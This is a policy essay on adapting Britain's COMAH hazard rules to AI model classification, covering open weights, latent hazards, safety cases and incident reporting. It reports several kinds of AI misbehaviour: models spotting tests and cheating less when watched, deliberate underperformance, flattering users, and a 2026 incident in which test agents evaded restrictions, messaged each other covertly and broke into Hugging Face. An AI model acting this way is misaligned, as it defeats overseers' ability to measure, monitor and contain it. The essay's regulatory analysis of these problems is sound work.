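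### Is there anything to inventory?

A sceptic could conclude that the industrial analogy fails because a regulator of information has nothing to inventory. Inspectors can agree on how many tonnes of a chemical a site holds, but the danger of a piece of information depends on who reads it, what else they know, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Past attempts to restrict information have also fared badly. The US government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* and most of its limits on encryption, and its advisers on H5N1 reversed their position within months. On this view, regulators should concentrate on what they can count, such as chips, laboratory equipment and orders for synthetic DNA, and help potential victims protect themselves.

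The opposing view is that COMAH's method still works if capability and access replace tonnage. Tonnage is only a proxy for how much damage an accident could do. Capability tests are a less precise proxy for the same thing, and the rest of the method does not depend on tonnage. The failures above also involved people who wanted to publish, whereas the developer of a closed model has commercial reasons to keep its weights secret, which is what the regulator wants too.

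The second view is more convincing for closed models. A regulator should classify these models by capability and set each developer's duties according to who has access. Suppose two developers have models that can take over a small company's network. Both would be high hazard. A developer that served only 50 vetted security firms might have to keep records of how those firms used the model, while one that sold to the public would also have to block attacks and monitor its customers. If either developer widened access, its duties would change without a new test of the model.

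The elements of COMAH do not all transfer equally well:

| Element of COMAH | Use for AI models |
|---|---|
| Duty to demonstrate that the safety measures are adequate | Transfers almost unchanged |
| Tiers with stricter duties | Transfer, with ability in place of tonnage |
| Published list | Transfers if it names abilities and leaves out test tasks |
| Notice of significant changes | Has to cover new tools, further training and wider access |
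| Classification by the operator | Needs outside testers, because nobody can simply weigh an ability |
| Adding up different hazards | Needs case-by-case judgement, because abilities have no common unit |
| A site with a boundary | Works for the holder of a closed model, fails for published weights |
| Removal of the hazard | Works for a closed model, fails for published weights |

The duty to demonstrate safety is the most valuable of these. COMAH requires every operator to show the authority that it has taken all necessary measures, and to help inspectors gather the information they need. A similar duty for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best. If experts split 12 to 6 over whether a model was dangerous, the developer would have to produce better evidence or accept the stricter class.

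### Openly released weights

Open weights are the hardest case because nobody is in charge of the hazard after release. COMAH places duties on an operator, but thousands of people may hold a downloaded model, most of them unknown to the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues count a model as openly released even if its licence restricts its use. Criminals can ignore such a licence, though it might influence a company.

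The regulator therefore must do most of its work before the release. It should try to remove the model's safeguards by further training, then test the model and allow for later improvements. If better tools raised the model's success rate in a simulated attack from 20% to 60% a year after release, a stricter classification would not affect the people who already had a copy. The regulator would also have to charge any service fee before release, since there may be nobody to bill afterwards.

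The judge's comparison of mistakes in the *Progressive* case supports caution here, because a developer who waits can still publish weights next year but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Delay also withholds benefits. Open weights let researchers study a model closely and let a hospital run one without sending patient records to another company. They also help defenders when a commercial model is too expensive or its developer won't serve them.

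Advocates of open release can also borrow the argument American encryption companies used, that similar products are already available. If criminals can download an equally capable model today, blocking another one achieves little. But a regulator that compared each model only with the latest free rival could allow a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. Ten releases that each raised an attack's success rate by 3 percentage points would raise it by 30 points in total, though none would look dangerous on its own. COMAH avoids this problem with chemicals by counting the total on the site, however small the latest delivery. An AI regulator could similarly measure every model against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does for biological dangers, and consider separately whether stopping a release would still do any good.

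Delaying the release of the weights is probably the best compromise for a model that defenders could use to repair the flaws it finds. The developer would first offer the model on its own servers to software companies, hospitals and banks, then publish the weights once tests showed that its attacks mostly failed against repaired systems. A delay suits hacking better than biology because a new vaccine can take far longer than a software update. A regulator has a good reason to refuse the release of a model that could help somebody make a virus if defences against that virus would take years.

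Some dangerous weights will get out anyway, through theft, a mistaken test or a developer in another country. If developers sent a notice like the one encryption programmers sent in 2000, the regulator would at least know about lawful releases. It could then warn companies likely to be vulnerable to a model's attacks, and ask suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders more carefully.

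## How can a classification deal with dangers that do not show in tests?

Setting duties by ability and access works only if somebody knows what the model can do, and tests give an incomplete answer. A latent hazard is a danger that is present when a regulator classifies a model but that the tests do not show, or whose harm appears only later. AI models can have four kinds:

- The model has a dangerous ability that the testers did not manage to bring out.
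- The model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently from how it would in real use.
- Someone adds the ability after the classification, with better tools, further training or more computation.
- The model harms a small share of its users, or harms each of them slightly, and nobody notices until the total is large.

### Abilities that testers did not bring out

When a model fails a test, that does not prove it lacks the ability, as AISI found with GPT-5.5. A regulator can reduce this problem by paying a second team to beat the first team's score. Five hundred hours of that team's work would cost about $333,000 at the $667 hourly rate in the earlier budget example. If skilled people with a good incentive can't raise the score in that time, a large hidden ability is less likely, though still possible.

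### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given one random transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Needham and colleagues (2025), using different transcripts, had found scores of up to 0.83.

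Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they do so unprompted. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and one that does think about it may behave no differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behaviour by examining what happens inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains, with some justification, that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

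Models can behave either better or worse in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in comparable real work and in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings they come across. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

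The likely reason is that the models guessed wrong about what the test was for. Agents that correctly worked out its purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Agents that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. The tests were only approximately matched to real work.

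Another experiment found the more worrying pattern: a model behaved better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

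A regulator therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed number of points to every score. It can make tests more realistic, but it has to keep doing so. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a test may make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is, and that a setting which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Nor can a regulator assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it. In its safety report on Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic admits that the model can often tell a test from real use without saying so.

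The main danger for classification by capability is a model that deliberately underperforms, and for decisions about safeguards it is a model that behaves well only while somebody is checking.

### Abilities added after classification

New software or further training can make a model's classification out of date at any time. The gains can be large, as with the software features that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 and the later improvements that Heim and Koessler described. But these examples don't show how much the next tool will improve a model's abilities in hacking or biology.

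The software around a model also affects its behaviour. OpenAI found that running one of its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to break into the systems around it during a hacking test. A customer who connects the same model to different software may lose much of that protection. A classification should therefore state which software and tools it assumes.

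### Harm that builds up slowly

Britain's COMAH Regulations cover an illness that appears years later, but only if it was caused by a major accident, such as a large release of a dangerous substance. Asbestos, which harms people who breathe in its fibres during ordinary work, is not on the COMAH list.

In 1930 two British factory inspectors reported that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined had scarred lungs. Rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, and the Health and Safety Executive estimates that asbestos now kills about 5,000 people a year.

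PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Much of the evidence about one of them, PFOA, came from a lawsuit over a DuPont plant in West Virginia. DuPont paid for a study of about 69,000 people, led by three epidemiologists whom both sides agreed on. By 2012, the epidemiologists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. The United States set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024.

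Governments responded to both substances with exposure limits, product bans, water standards and long-term health studies. A lower threshold quantity for factories would have done little about either one.

Chatbots could do similar slow harm. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames GPT-4o's flattery of users on training that rewarded answers they had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI withdrew one update because it made the model too flattering. The post alleges that the model still contributed to delusions and suicides, but it is an opinion piece and poor evidence of how often this happened. A test of hacking or virology skills would not have found the problem.

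Even a well-designed test would probably miss a rare harm. If a chatbot seriously damaged the mental health of one user in 100,000 each year, testers who simulated 10,000 users for a year would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases. With 100 million real users, it would harm 1,000 people a year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, and most were supposed to work alone. They got around both restrictions, left messages for each other in a shared internal system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) cites METR's figures that about 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged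 more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. A regulator that checked models only at release would never have examined it.

The warning signs appeared during training. An agent left the first message on 12 May, two months before the break-in, and by late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

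The test scores would not have revealed the danger, because the break-in did not raise them. Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating and wrongly believed they needed more. The agents also achieved much more by sharing discoveries and computing power than one could have alone, so a test of a single agent would have understated what the group could do.

The test created the risk, much as a safety test led to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. A regulator that asks testers to remove a model's safeguards also has to make sure the test site is secure. COMAH has checks before construction and before operation. The AI equivalent would be one check before a large training run and another before the developer tests the model's hacking ability or uses it internally.

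### Provisional classification

A regulator can put a new model in the high-hazard class before anyone has tested it, and leave it there until the evidence supports a lower class. Caputo and colleagues would assign a model a preliminary class before training, based on a forecast from its planned computation, data and design. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, would begin immediately. Caputo and colleagues warn that forecasts are less reliable for specialised biological models and for models that reason at length before answering.

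This approach also deals with inconclusive tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Strict duties that applied only after a bad result would not cover that model, but under a provisional classification they would continue.

The main drawback is delay. If a new model would earn an extra $100 million a month, holding it back for two months would lose the developer $200 million, as much as the regulator in the earlier example spends in a year. A start-up with only one product might not survive the wait. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, and it describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The regulator could reduce these losses by allowing a limited release to vetted customers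 during the provisional period.

### Repeated classification and triggers for review

Caputo and colleagues would classify a model again during training, after training and after any later improvements. Four full reviews for each of 15 models, at $2.5 million per review, would cost $150 million a year, three-quarters of the example budget. The regulator could spend less by running short tests at most of these points and doing a full review only if a model did better than forecast.

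Old models need retesting too, because a new tool may improve all of them at once. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. With 100 old models in ten groups, this would cost $25 million instead of $250 million. The method works only if similar models gain about equally from the same tool, which nobody has established.

Certain events should also trigger a review, whatever the schedule. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative example in which the developer allows for a year of expected progress in tools and prompts, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original compute. If either limit is exceeded, the developer has to justify the model's safety again. The 10% limit looks too generous, since fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%. A better trigger would be a rise of, say, ten percentage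 points in the model's score on a standard set of hacking tasks since the last classification, however many small changes produced it.

A new jailbreak should also lead to a review, but of the safeguards. It makes the model's abilities easier to misuse without changing them, so it raises the risk but not the hazard.

### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal all four kinds of latent hazard, though often only after someone has been harmed. They also help developers improve tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, then built new tests from those failures. Improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

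Incident reports would cost a regulator little to handle. At $667 an hour, spending ten hours on each of 1,000 reports a year would cost about $6.7 million. But a law that covers only serious incidents might have missed the messages that agents left in May, because nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. Developers should also have to report near misses, including any case in which an agent escapes its restrictions during a test.

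A developer that monitors its models carefully will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them, so it may look worse. The regulator should therefore penalize developers for hiding incidents or failing to act on them. To detect slow harm, the regulator also needs independent researchers who can compare users with similar people who don't use the product, since a company may never learn what happened to a customer who stopped logging in.

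### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board uses it to make a decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues trace the method to industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. After those accidents, critics argued that following design rules did not make companies think hard enough about safety. COMAH's safety report works in a similar way.

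The sample safety case in their paper is meant to show that a model has less than a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer could show this by observation, since it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident. Developers have to rely on other evidence, and the simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. This argument is weakest against latent hazards, because it depends on the tests having found everything important.

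A safety case can also argue that the developer would notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, is checking claims of this kind, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining controls and that monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so. Apollo is sending six people for four months, which would cost about $2 million at Thomas's benchmark for pay. Another assessor, Transluce, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

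thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they do not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI also chose them itself. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say safety cases create false confidence because a good one is hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The Hugging Face incident partly supports the critics. OpenAI had tested the system that was supposed to isolate its agents, so a safety case written in June could have been honest and well supported but still wrong. Its reviewers might still have asked why nobody was monitoring the tests, which a list of capability scores would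 not prompt them to ask.

### When precaution should stop

The strongest objection to treating models as high hazard until someone proves otherwise is that such a rule could cover every model forever, because any test might have missed something. Inspectors would then have less time for the dangerous models, and developers of harmless ones would pay for reviews that could never clear them.

A regulator could limit the number of models that enter the class provisionally by applying the rule only to a model that outscores every cleared model on at least one test of a dangerous ability. If developers released 60 models in a year and six met that condition, full reviews would cost $15 million instead of $150 million. Each of the other models could go into the same class as the most similar model the regulator had already examined.

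The regulator also has to say in advance what evidence would be enough to leave the class. A developer might have to show three things:

- The model scored below the pass mark, with a safety margin, in the best set-up that anyone had found.
- A second team failed to raise the score much in 500 hours.
- Monitoring during a limited release found no serious incidents and no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose.

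The regulator would then have 90 days to move the model to a lower class or explain in writing which specific evidence was missing. A general concern that something might still be wrong would not be enough. Some dangerous models would be moved to a lower class, and the regulator would have to identify them later, in reviews prompted by the triggers.

Harm that develops slowly needs a separate rule. To be 95% confident that a chatbot seriously harms fewer than one user in 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 users for a year without finding a case. Keeping a model in the high-hazard class for that long would be excessive if its only known danger was that many people might use it. A duty to monitor users' health that depends on the number of users would fit that danger better and also cover a popular chatbot that was far too weak to break into a network.
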